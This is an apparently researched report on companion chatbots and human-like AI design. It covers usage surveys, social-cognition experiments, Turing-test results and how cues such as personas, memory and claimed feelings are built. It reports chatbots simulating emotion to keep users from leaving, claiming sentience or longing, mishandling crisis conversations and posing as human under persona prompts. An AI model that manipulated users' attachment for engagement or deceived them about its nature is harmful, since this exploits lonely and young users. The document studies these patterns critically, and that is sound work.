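# AI Products That Act Like People: The Economic Pressure to Exploit Human Social Responses

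## What are these products, and why do they worry people?

A companion chatbot is a program that a company designs to act as a friend, partner or character with whom the user has a continuing relationship. Most people type to it on a phone, and it replies in fluent, personal language. If a user says they are going to bed, the chatbot may reply, "I'll miss you." *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), gives that line as an example of the emotion that chatbots simulate when users try to leave. A large language model, not a person, produces the words. The model is a statistical system that developers train on vast amounts of text, and it generates a likely continuation of the conversation. A user can know this and still feel a slight urge to stay or to type something kind back.

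The pull of these products comes from social cognition, the mental processes by which people perceive, interpret and respond to other minds. A name, a voice, a memory of last week's conversation or talk of feelings can trigger these processes even when no other mind is there. Each is a social cue, a feature that suggests a person is present. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. A social response is behaviour that people normally show to each other, such as politeness, trust or guilt, directed at a machine. Users responded this way to ELIZA, a simple chat program, as early as 1966.

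### The kinds of product

Companion chatbots are one kind of special-purpose product. Companies build these products around one use, such as companionship or selling, even if the underlying language model is general-purpose. General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are chatbots that companies offer for many tasks.

Companion and character apps are the best-known special-purpose products of this sort. Replika gives the user a single lasting companion to name and customise, while Character.AI offers a large catalogue of characters, many written by other users. Toy makers put similar software into plush animals and small robots that talk with children. A few start-ups sell wearable "friends", such as a pendant that uses a microphone to follow the wearer's day and sends comments on it.

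Simulations of the dead use a person's messages and recordings to imitate them. In *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, Pataranutaporn and Mahari trace Replika to an attempt to bring back a dead best friend. Coaching and therapy bots talk a user through a problem as a counsellor would. Conversational sales agents sell to customers by text or voice, and their relationship with a customer may last only a few minutes.

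Most of these products serve a narrow purpose but run on a general-purpose language model, which makes them cheap to launch. A start-up can avoid the main expense, training a capable model, by renting one from a developer. It then adds instructions that describe a character, a store of facts about the user, a voice and a payment page. JCOTS cites a study that searched Apple's and Google's app stores for phrases such as "AI Girlfriend" and examined more than 400 apps, which suggests how easy it is to enter the market. Because entry is cheap, a firm that gives up a profitable tactic will probably have rivals that keep using it.

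### How many people use them

Published figures for the United States range from 4% of adults to 72% of teenagers, and much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted. Two surveys cover adults: *Americans and AI 2026*, for the polling organisation Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), and *The Rise of AI Companions*, from Elon University (2026). Three cover teenagers or children: *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, for the advocacy group Common Sense Media (Robb and Mann, 2025); *How Teens Use and View AI*, also for Pew (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026); and *AI Use by Tweens and Teens*, from Common Sense Media (2026).

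| Survey | Who answered, and when | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults, February 2026 | Using a chatbot "for companionship", with no further definition | 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults, February 2026 | Using a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Elon University | US adult internet users, May 2026 | Using a language model such as ChatGPT in the past six months for any of seven purposes, from amusement to romantic chat | 27% |
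| Robb and Mann | US teenagers aged 13 to 17, spring 2025 | Ever using an "AI companion", under a definition that could include ChatGPT | 72% |
| McClain and colleagues | US teenagers aged 13 to 17, autumn 2025 | Ever using a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| McClain and colleagues | US teenagers aged 13 to 17, autumn 2025 | Ever using a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media | US children aged 9 to 17 who use AI, March 2026 | Ever discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |

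The adult figures of 27% and 4% are fairly consistent, because Elon University's 27% includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement or for advice about a friendship. Within that group, 20% had turned to a chatbot for company when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, and 9% had used one for romantic chat, or about 2%. So roughly one American adult in twenty uses a chatbot for companionship in the ordinary sense. About twice as many use one for emotional support, and the share is higher among the young, as the title of Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* indicates. JCOTS puts the combined share for the two uses at 14% of adults, apparently by adding Pew's 10% and 4%. One person can answer yes to both questions, so the true share is between 10% and 14%.

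People can use a chatbot without feeling attached to it. In the Elon group, 31% called their chatbot a friend, 53% said it was not a friend, and 15% chose "it's more complicated than that".

The 72% figure for teenagers needs the most care because the survey defined AI companions broadly. Researchers described them to respondents as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) notes that the category included tools like ChatGPT as well as dedicated apps. According to Klein's *One-Third of Teens Are as 'Satisfied' Talking to a Chatbot* (2025), Robb, one of the two researchers, found the number so high that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with the language models behind them, though he still thought a lot of children were using companions. The Pew questions, which name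 a specific activity, give a firmer lower estimate of 12% to 16%.

Younger children, too, are more likely to talk to a chatbot about their feelings than to prefer it to a person. Only 5% of all the children Common Sense Media surveyed would take their feelings or personal problems to a chatbot first, compared with 56% who would go to a trusted adult and 32% who would go to a friend. Among children who rated their lives at six out of ten or lower, 16% would go to a chatbot first.

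Worldwide numbers are rougher. Psychiatric Times (2026) puts downloads of companion apps at more than 250 million and regular users in the tens of millions, which would mean a large share of the people who try one do not keep using it.

### The worry as an argument

Pataranutaporn and Mahari complain that public concern about AI dwells on subversion, in which systems escape human control, and neglects seduction. The public has since come some way towards them. In a Pew survey of June 2026, 39% of American adults thought that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% thought the reverse, as Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports. But unease is not an argument. The argument has three premises:

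1. People respond socially to cues that are cheap to produce.
2. Companies can turn those responses into money.
3. What earns the money can differ from what is good for the user.

If all three hold, companies face steady pressure to build products that exploit social responses, even when users end up worse off. This can happen without anyone intending harm, because a company only has to keep the features that make money.

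The third premise depends largely on engagement, meaning how much people use a product, which companies measure in messages, minutes or sessions. JCOTS points out that a chatbot that ends its replies with questions may help users find information they would otherwise have missed, but may also draw them into long conversations that raise the risk of dependence. A company that counts messages records the same gain in both cases. Raedler, Swaroop and Pan argue in a 2025 paper, summarised in Iyer's *New Research Sheds Light on AI ‘Companions’* (2025), that the aim of maximising engagement already guides the design of companions, from human-like voices to constant agreement and daily rewards. One person in the Elon survey, who compared the relationship to a friendship, wrote that AI does not care but is good at creating the feeling that it does, which is "what it is paid to do".

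Each premise could be wrong and still needs testing. Users may only be playing along, as readers do with characters in a novel, and the cues may affect them less once the novelty fades. Attached users could spend hours with a product without bringing in revenue, while each reply uses computing power that the company must pay for. The financial accounts of firms such as Character.AI offer some evidence on whether attachment is profitable. The interests of company and user may also overlap more than critics suppose, because people tend to cancel subscriptions that make them miserable, and a product could make money by relieving loneliness. JCOTS itself concedes that there is little evidence yet that particular design features cause emotional harm across whole populations.

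### Companions and general assistants

Anyone who wants to act on the argument has to decide which products it covers. Virginia's legislature considered two definitions in 2026. A House bill covered "companion chatbots", which it defined as systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. A Senate bill defined its scope broadly enough to include general assistants. Legislators sent both bills to JCOTS for study, and JCOTS favored a broad definition. It found that separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship is "not meaningful from a policy standpoint".

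The best evidence for this finding is that much companion use appears to take place on general-purpose chatbots. Of the people whom Elon University counted as companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. One Elon respondent calls ChatGPT "Bestie". JCOTS cites similar evidence from Britain. In a 2025 survey of teenage users of AI companions, 78% named ChatGPT as their preferred companion, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support did so with a product marketed for companionship. People can also start using a chatbot for tasks and come to use the same product for companionship. A six-month study described this "relational drift", in which conversations that began with a task became intimate.

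JCOTS adds that general assistants and companion apps have become more alike. Both run on the same technology, and the makers of general assistants also work on personality. OpenAI reportedly trains its models to be empathetic and engaging, and Anthropic writes of cultivating a "warm relationship" with users, though it also doesn't want them to see the relationship as more than it is. Families have sued makers of both kinds of product over deaths.

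Some of the evidence for keeping the distinction comes from the same commission. In a 2025 test of 25 chatbots, researchers posed as adolescents in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or a sexual assault. The ten general assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the fifteen companion chatbots. The assistants referred the user to a specific source of help in 73.3% of cases, compared with 11.1% for the companions. JCOTS also reports that companion chatbots more often claim to be sentient and more often have sexualised conversations. The gap may have narrowed since Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in 2025, but a difference this large is hard to explain as a matter of labelling.

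These findings are compatible because companion apps can be several times worse per conversation while general assistants, with many times more users, account for more of the total harm. A law limited to products marketed as companions would therefore miss most of the people it was meant to protect, but one that treated every chatbot alike would put the same duties on a homework helper as on an "AI girlfriend". JCOTS tries to avoid both problems by covering all chatbots at first, then exempting those whose makers can demonstrate safeguards or whose structure limits the risk, for instance by keeping no memory between conversations.

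The commission's finding doesn't change the economic difference between companion apps and general assistants. A companion app has little to sell except the relationship, so almost all of its revenue depends on the user's attachment. The maker of a general assistant can also charge for code, search and office work, and a customer who feels nothing for the assistant may still pay for it. The difference is one of degree, and it shrinks when an assistant's maker starts to judge the product by how long people spend talking to it.

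## How readily do people treat machines as social beings?

A customer who types "thank you" to a chatbot may think a human employee is answering, or she may know it is software but suspect it has feelings. She may also believe neither and type it out of habit, as people do after getting help. Discussions of AI products often treat these cases as the same, although the evidence for them differs a good deal. A company can profit from customers mistaking software for a person only until they learn what it is, but the habit of thanking may persist even if every screen is labeled "AI". The argument's first premise, that people respond socially to cues that are cheap to produce, requires only that people have such habits.

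### Moving shapes and ELIZA

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed college students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described the shapes as living beings, nearly always people, and many told a story. In one account, a man has arranged to meet a girl, and she turns up with another man.

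The shapes had no faces and made no sound, so the students had only movement to go on. But Heider and Simmel measured how the students described the film. "The big triangle chased the disc" is about the shortest accurate description of what it shows, and a student could write that without believing that triangles want things. The experiment shows how readily people see behaviour in social terms, but it gave the students no chance to respond socially to the shapes, for example by being kind or rude to them.

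Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum calls it the first chatbot. Users typed sentences and the program typed replies. Weizenbaum (1966) set out the program's rules in full in *ELIZA*, expecting its apparent magic to disappear once readers saw how simple the rules were.

The program scanned each sentence for keywords on a list and gave priority to those with a higher rank. Each keyword had templates for splitting up a sentence, and each template had recipes for building a reply. For example, when a user typed "It seems that you hate me", one template matched any words followed by "you", any words, and "me", which split the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The recipe kept only the third piece and inserted it into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate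 you". The program had no representation of hatred, and the same recipe worked equally well for "love" or "bore".

When ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a remark without content or returned to something from earlier in the conversation. Weizenbaum's sample dialogue ends with what looks like an example. The user has been talking about a frightened father and, when asked what else comes to mind, types only "Bullies". ELIZA then prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend who made the user come, a detail from near the start. The program had only retrieved an old sentence, but the reply reads like shrewd insight.

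Much of ELIZA's effect came from the role it played. Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the speaker, who then protects the feeling of being understood by crediting the listener with knowledge and insight. He also found that ELIZA worked best when users were told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist, so some of them were playing a part from the start.

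In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with the program. Such reactions troubled him, and he concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could induce delusional thinking in normal people. The story is thin evidence for a delusion, because Weizenbaum did not report how many users reacted this way, and someone writing in a diary would also want privacy. It does suggest that the secretary had typed something personal to what she knew was a program.

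### The politeness experiment

Anecdotes like this one could not settle whether people really treat computers socially or just talk as if they do. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, working at Stanford University with Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and others, tested this by taking experiments from social psychology, replacing one of the people with a computer and looking for the same result. The research programme became known as "computers are social actors", or CASA.

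Its founding experiment, published in 1994, concerned politeness. People usually give a kinder verdict when the person they are judging asks for it than when a third party does. Nass and his colleagues tested whether a computer would get the same courtesy:

1. A student worked at a computer that presented 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. The experimenter said that the computer chose the facts to suit what the student already knew. In reality every student saw the same 20.
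2. The computer then gave a 12-question multiple-choice test, also identical for everyone.
3. It told every student that eight of the answers were right and, question by question, displayed praise for its own teaching. This made it plain which verdict would count as the polite one.
4. The student rated the computer's performance on 21 adjectives, such as "competent", "fair" and "friendly". Ten students did this on the computer that had taught them. Ten others went to the next room and answered the same questions on an identical machine.

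Students who rated the computer that had taught them gave it an average of 5.6 on a ten-point index when they answered on that same computer, and 4.5 when they answered on a different one. The first group's answers also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies because they expected honest opinions to vary more. Both groups had the same teaching, test and questions, and differed only in which machine they used to give their ratings. That difference should matter only if a low rating might hurt someone's feelings. Computers have no feelings to hurt, so Nass's group counted the higher ratings as a social response.

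The researchers had removed most of the obvious social cues. The program had no voice or face, called itself "this computer" instead of "I", and never used the student's name. The remaining cues were text, some back-and-forth, and a job that people usually do.

In other experiments in the series, people preferred computers that flattered them and cooperated more with a computer that belonged to their own colour-coded team, according to *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of on-screen characters in health programs. In a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Nass, people did more work for a computer that had earlier helped them. Reeves and Nass concluded that everyone responds this way automatically, whatever their age or experience. They argued that the human brain evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, and that it has had no time to adapt.

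### The replication that failed

If that were right, the politeness experiment should work whenever it is run. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it at Radboud University in the Netherlands, following the original scripts but leaving out a third group that had answered on paper. Of the 132 participants, 74 answered on the same computer and 58 on a different one. Answers in both groups averaged 5.7 and were equally spread out.

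The new result deserves more weight than the old one. With ten students in a group, a difference can easily arise by chance, and the 1994 gap of roughly one and a half standard deviations was extremely large for psychology. A rough calculation from the new group sizes rules out a politeness effect larger than about a third of a standard deviation.

Heyselaar attributes the change to novelty. The Stanford students used email and word processors daily, but few people then had the internet at home, and a computer that taught and gave feedback was unfamiliar. By 2022 it was ordinary. Earlier studies loosely fit this pattern. Some that tested newer devices, such as a voice-operated navigation system in 2005, found social responses, while some that tested familiar devices did not. If Heyselaar is right, people respond socially to today's chatbots because they are new, and the effect could disappear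 within a generation.

That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it. The original finding may have been a fluke, in which case there was no effect to wear off. Dutch students may also rate a lesson on American dating habits differently from Californian students. Heyselaar herself raises the possibility that participants were polite on both machines because people now assume that computers share data. Other researchers had found in 2011 that people using cloud services respond more to the company behind the service than to the machine in front of them. The Dutch averages are also closer to the "polite" Stanford score of 5.6 than to the franker 4.5. This hints that participants were polite on both machines, though scores from samples three decades apart are hardly comparable.

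For companion products, studies that follow the same people over time give more useful evidence about novelty. In one study that Heyselaar cites, participants talked to a chatbot repeatedly over three weeks, and their ratings of its likability and their intimacy with it fell with each conversation. Children who learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching lost the advantage after about three weeks. However, the chatbot in the first study predates current language models. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a study of how people adapt their speech to chatbots, predicts that people will respond socially to these models too, partly because the models are still new and partly because their social cues are much richer than a desktop computer's.

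When people respond socially to a machine, the response is usually weaker than it would be to a person. *One size fits all?* found that people did not extend the same consideration to robots as to humans in a test of everyday considerateness, even after the researchers adapted the test for robots. It also cites work with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other, where people cooperated more with humans than with robots. So Reeves and Nass were wrong that any talking machine sets off a social reflex in everyone. The evidence fits better with a response that depends on the machine, the setting and the person.

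### Why people respond, and who responds most

In 2000, Nass and Moon attributed the response to mindlessness, the psychologist Ellen Langer's term for following a familiar script without paying attention to the details that make it inappropriate. Words on a screen and turn-taking prompt the user to follow the script for conversation. If asked, the same user will say that computers have no feelings and that people don't need to be polite to them. Nass and Moon thought this ruled out anthropomorphism, which they took to mean a sincere belief that the machine has human qualities.

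If people respond socially to machines because they don't notice that a social script doesn't fit, distracting them should make their responses more social. A 2010 experiment by Eun-Ju Lee found something close to this. Participants liked a computer that flattered them, but they also grew suspicious of it and dismissed its answers more often. The suspicion disappeared when they did a second task at the same time.

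Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a different account in 2007. Their three-factor theory is about when people attribute human traits to something. The first factor is the knowledge that comes to mind. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to understand other things, but they do so less when they have a good alternative, such as knowing how a program works. The second is the need to predict. Someone facing an erratic machine wants to know what it will do next, and may explain its behavior by saying it's in a bad mood. The third is the need for contact, which leads people short of company to look for it more widely, including in things that aren't people.

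The accounts make different predictions about lonely users. If the response is an automatic script, lonely people should show it about as much as everyone else, and Reeves and Nass said it held "for every group we have tested". The three-factor theory predicts that lonely people will see more humanity in a machine and that having company will weaken this tendency. Epley and his colleagues found support for the first prediction in 2008, when lonelier participants were more inclined to describe gadgets as having minds of their own.

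Evidence from chatbot users weakly supports the same conclusion. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of the companion app Replika, recruited through a research website and fan groups. All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The Replika users were lonelier on average, by about 0.3 standard deviations, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They were clearly more depressed and had a stronger general tendency to attribute minds to robots and other machines. The groups hardly differed in most aspects of personality.

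A survey at a single moment cannot show whether lonely people choose Replika, whether Replika makes people lonely, or whether something else, such as a divorce, leads to both. The comparison also did not test the theory's central claim, which is about how lonelier and less lonely people perceive the same machine. Still, both theories could be right, because one describes behaviour and the other describes attribution. Nearly everyone might be polite to machines out of habit, while those who become attached to them are mostly people with little other company. That would matter commercially, because the users most responsive to a companion would be those with the fewest alternatives to it.

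### Do people think that chatbots have minds?

Language models made it more urgent to ask whether people believe machines have feelings, because the models can write fluently about having them. In 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents how capable ChatGPT was of conscious experience, and two-thirds attributed at least some to it. In the University of Waterloo's 2024 announcement of the result, Colombatto, who works there, said that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality".

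The two-thirds includes everyone who chose 2 or more on a scale from 1 (ChatGPT clearly does not have conscious experiences) to 100 (it clearly does), so it doesn't show that most respondents believed ChatGPT was conscious. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) put the same question to 410 American adults in the summer of 2024. 57% gave a rating above 1, but the median rating was 6. The average was higher, at 21.5, because a minority gave high ratings.

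The same participants rated ChatGPT on 20 mental capacities. Those related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, averaged 59 out of 100, while those related to experience, such as happiness and fear, averaged 12. People evidently treat intelligence and experience as separate parts of having a mind, and credit a chatbot mostly with intelligence. Participants also answered questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answers after seeing advice labelled as ChatGPT's. Those who rated it as more intelligent took the advice more often, while those who credited it with more capacity for experience took it slightly less often.

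Other surveys produce very different totals, mainly because they ask different questions. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) reports that only 11 of 123 respondents rated it "completely unlikely" that AI could have subjective experience. But the question was about possibility and the scale had five points, so the more than 90% who did not rule it out include anyone who thought it barely possible. Manoli and colleagues asked more directly whether any existing AI is sentient, meaning capable of good and bad experiences such as happiness and suffering. Among the heavy ChatGPT users, 8.9% thought so, compared with 27.7% of the Replika users. The Replika figure is high for a belief that most experts reject, but it is still a minority of a group that one would expect to be unusually receptive.

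The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity weakens people's belief that chatbots may be conscious. The share of Americans giving ChatGPT some possibility of consciousness fell from 67% to 57% in 13 months as chatbots became ordinary, which the novelty account would predict. The later survey added the advice task, but participants who did it before giving their ratings did not rate ChatGPT as less conscious, so the task probably doesn't explain the drop. But in the 2023 survey, the people who used ChatGPT most were the most likely to attribute consciousness to it. Use may foster the belief, or people who are open to it may enjoy talking to chatbots more. Without a study that follows the same users for years, we can't learn much from either pattern about how an individual's view changes.

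### Mistaking a chatbot for a person

The most direct evidence on whether people mistake machines for humans comes from the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A human judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. The machine passes if judges do no better than guessing.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 such games with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each game lasted up to five minutes. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give 50%. The "persona" was an instruction to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, the language models still had instructions to convince the judge that they were human.

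| System | Picked as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1, with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

Judges who chose between GPT-4.5 and a human picked GPT-4.5 nearly three times in four. Those conversations lasted five minutes, which may be too short to detect a machine. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and a fixed 15 minutes, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, but ELIZA in only 17%. People who knew about language models or frequently used chatbots were not better judges in any of the experiments.

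The judges' methods help explain why they failed. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions or experiences in half. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. When judges gave reasons for a verdict, they cited the style of the writing or the flow of the conversation far more often than intelligence. Models can easily imitate all of this because their training text is full of people describing their lives. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen thinks the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make.

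It is less clear how far the result extends beyond typed English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and local culture to expose the model. Across 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. This met the researchers' preset criterion for a pass, although the sample was small. In early 2026, people could still often detect machines in spoken conversation. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that listen and talk, and found that human judges were right 73% of the time.

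Judges in these games know that one of the parties is a machine and are trying to identify it. People chatting with a stranger on a dating site or with a shop's customer service have less reason to be suspicious, so they may be easier to fool. A persona prompt, an instruction that describes a character, is the cheapest component of a companion app, and it doubled GPT-4.5's chance of passing for human in the experiment.

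### Attachment without belief

However, people can become attached to a chatbot without mistaking it for a human. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA in the Turing test, but Manoli and colleagues note that when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily brought it back. Those users knew they had been talking to a machine, since the app had "GPT" in its name.

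*Digital Companionship* includes interviews with 15 of the Replika users and 15 of the ChatGPT users, each lasting up to an hour and a half. Most people in both groups said "please" and "thank you" to their chatbot, even when using it for a task. About a third of the ChatGPT users had come to treat it as a confidant or counsellor, often after an upheaval such as a move to a new city. One first asked it for medical information about his son's chronic condition and later turned to it for comfort.

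The feelings went deeper among the Replika users. A 52-year-old man called himself married to his Replika, took his phone to the park for walks with her, and was expecting a virtual child with her. He also called it a "make-believe" world and said that a walk in the park was not the same without a hand to hold. A 50-year-old woman challenged her Replika about unconditional love, and it replied that it wanted a week or two away to rest. She was heartbroken and begged its forgiveness. She then erased the conversation from its memory, which suggests that she did not take it for a person.

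Manoli and colleagues call this "bounded personhood", meaning that users become deeply attached to a chatbot without granting that it is a person. But many of the Replika users they interviewed did attribute sentience or autonomy to their companion, and others were unsure or changed their minds during the interview. In the survey, Replika users reported far more love for their chatbot than ChatGPT users did, a gap of 1.3 standard deviations, although nearly three-quarters of the Replika users did not think that any existing AI is sentient. We can't tell from these averages how much of the love came from users who did think so. The study shows that people can become attached to a chatbot without believing it is sentient, but because the researchers recruited heavy users, it doesn't show how common this is among the millions who try a companion app.

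The pattern extends beyond romance. *The Embodied Hijack*, a theoretical paper on why disembodied AI affects people as it does, cites a systematic review that found that users regularly ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge have none. They did so most reliably when the system used language and its replies depended on what they had said. ELIZA did both with a list of keywords, and a modern chatbot does both far better at little cost to the company that runs it.

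## Which design choices make a machine seem more like a person?

Beyond fluent replies, a designer can choose from many social cues and add them one at a time. Suppose a user types late at night that she can't sleep and has a job interview in the morning. A chatbot could give her the same advice in any of these forms:

| Style | Reply | Social cues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Common advice is to get up, read something dull in dim light, and return to bed when sleepy." | Fluent language only |
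| Friendly | "That sounds stressful. I'd get up, read something dull in dim light, and go back to bed once you're sleepy. Do you want to practise a question or two first?" | Empathy, "I", a follow-up question |
| Strongly social | "Oh no, Maya, not again! You were like this before your driving test, and you passed. I get nervous at night too. Get up, read something dull in dim light, and go back to bed once you're sleepy. I'll be thinking of you tomorrow, so tell me everything!" | Her name, a memory, claimed feelings, self-disclosure, a continuing relationship |

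A language model can write any of the three at about the same cost. The third also needs separate software to keep a record of earlier conversations.

### How companies build each cue

Language models produce "I" and "I feel" by default because they learn from text that people wrote. Developers can make claims of feeling rarer or more common through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples or ratings. Some of these claims still appear in general assistants. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes a ChatGPT reply that implied both a longing and a body by expressing a wish to "reach through this screen and wrap my arms around you".

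A name and persona usually come from a system prompt, instructions that the company places before the user's first message and that the user doesn't normally see. A few words can be enough to create a persona. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) called its chatbot "AI-Bot-002" for some participants and "Jamie" for others, with a robot picture or a cartoon silhouette to match. In *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), a chatbot called Benji told students that it loved animals and had worked for an animal charity for two years. As early as 1995, *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues) reported from an experiment with 48 people that a minimal set of cues could give a computer a personality. A company can also fine-tune a model on a character's dialogue to keep the character consistent through long conversations.

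Voice and avatar are separate components. The voice comes either from speech software that reads the model's text aloud or from a model trained on audio that produces speech directly. The avatar may be a still picture or an animated figure. A company can change the avatar without changing the language model, which also makes the avatar an easy cue to test on its own.

Developers also have to add memory across sessions, because a language model by itself retains nothing between conversations. The product saves notes about the user, searches them when she returns, and adds the relevant ones to the text the model receives. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) describes one such system, MemoryBank, which also compiles a profile of the user's character and keeps or drops memories according to their age and importance.

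Developers create self-disclosure by instructing the model to talk about its persona's past and feelings, which it has to invent. They can also make the product start conversations. After a set time, or a few days of silence, the software prompts the model to write a message and delivers it as a notification that looks much like a text from a friend.

### Counting the cues in real models

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built an automated test called AnthroBench to measure how often chatbots produce such cues in text. It looks for 14 behaviours in four groups:

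- Claims to be a person: sentience, a personal history, personal relationships, and words such as "I" and "my".
- Claims of inner states: desires, emotions, and the ability to set goals and act on them.
- Claims of a body: having one, moving it, and sensing things with it.
- Relationship-building: empathy, validation (affirming the user's feelings or opinions as legitimate), relating to the user's experiences, and explicit mention of a friendship or romance with the user.

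The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, all released in 2024. One language model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each chatbot, on subjects from friendship to planning a trip. Three other models then judged every reply for 13 of the behaviours, while a simple program counted the pronouns. All four chatbots had similar profiles, with validation and first-person pronouns in more than half of their messages. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that developers train their models in similar ways, discouraging talk of a childhood or family while encouraging friendliness.

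For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the opening reply. Once a reply contained one such behaviour, the next reply was more likely to contain another. A safety test that checks only single replies would therefore miss much of this behaviour. The counts are less reliable for the more subjective cues. Human raters who checked a sample agreed about personal history 87% of the time but about empathy only 56%, little better than chance.

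In one experiment, 1,101 adults chatted for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini. The first had a system prompt to show many of the behaviours, and the second had one to show few. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, participants gave the first an average of 4 and the second 3.25. They also described the first in slightly more human terms when they wrote a paragraph about it. The experiment confirms that the behaviours together make a chatbot seem more human, but it can't show which of them caused the effect.

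### Seeming human without earning trust

People may not trust or use a product more because it seems more human. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested how design affected perceived humanness, trust and use among 2,400 people in six countries, who chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers used an earlier survey to identify the features users notice, then sorted them into two bundles. The first covered presentation: a human name and icon, informal language with emojis, and replies that varied in length and delay. The second covered sociability: warmth, empathy, social follow-up questions, and a style that adapted to the user's. Each participant got a chatbot with both bundles, one or neither, and everyone knew that it was an AI.

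On a five-point scale, presentation raised perceived human-likeness by 0.20 points, and sociability raised it by 0.18. Together they raised it by 0.39, about the sum of their separate effects. People also wrote more to the chatbot that had both, by a quarter of a standard deviation. They may have been partly imitating the chatbot, which also wrote more.

Participants did not trust the chatbot more when it was more human-like. In a game with real stakes, they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and they gave the most and least human-like versions practically the same amount. The sample was large enough to rule out an effect as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. This may be because participants had not rated the more human-like chatbot as more competent or intelligent.

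*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) also varied competence, and its results support that explanation. System prompts set a chatbot's traits at a minimal, medium or maximal level, and 115 people, mostly students, rated the resulting versions. Half the participants rated versions that differed in warmth and competence. The other half rated versions that differed in cognitive empathy (inferring what the user feels) and affective empathy (professing to share it). The table shows how much the ratings rose from the minimal to the maximal level, on a seven-point scale.

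| Trait | Rise in human-likeness | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Competence | No clear effect | 2.3 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Affective empathy | 0.5 | No clear effect |

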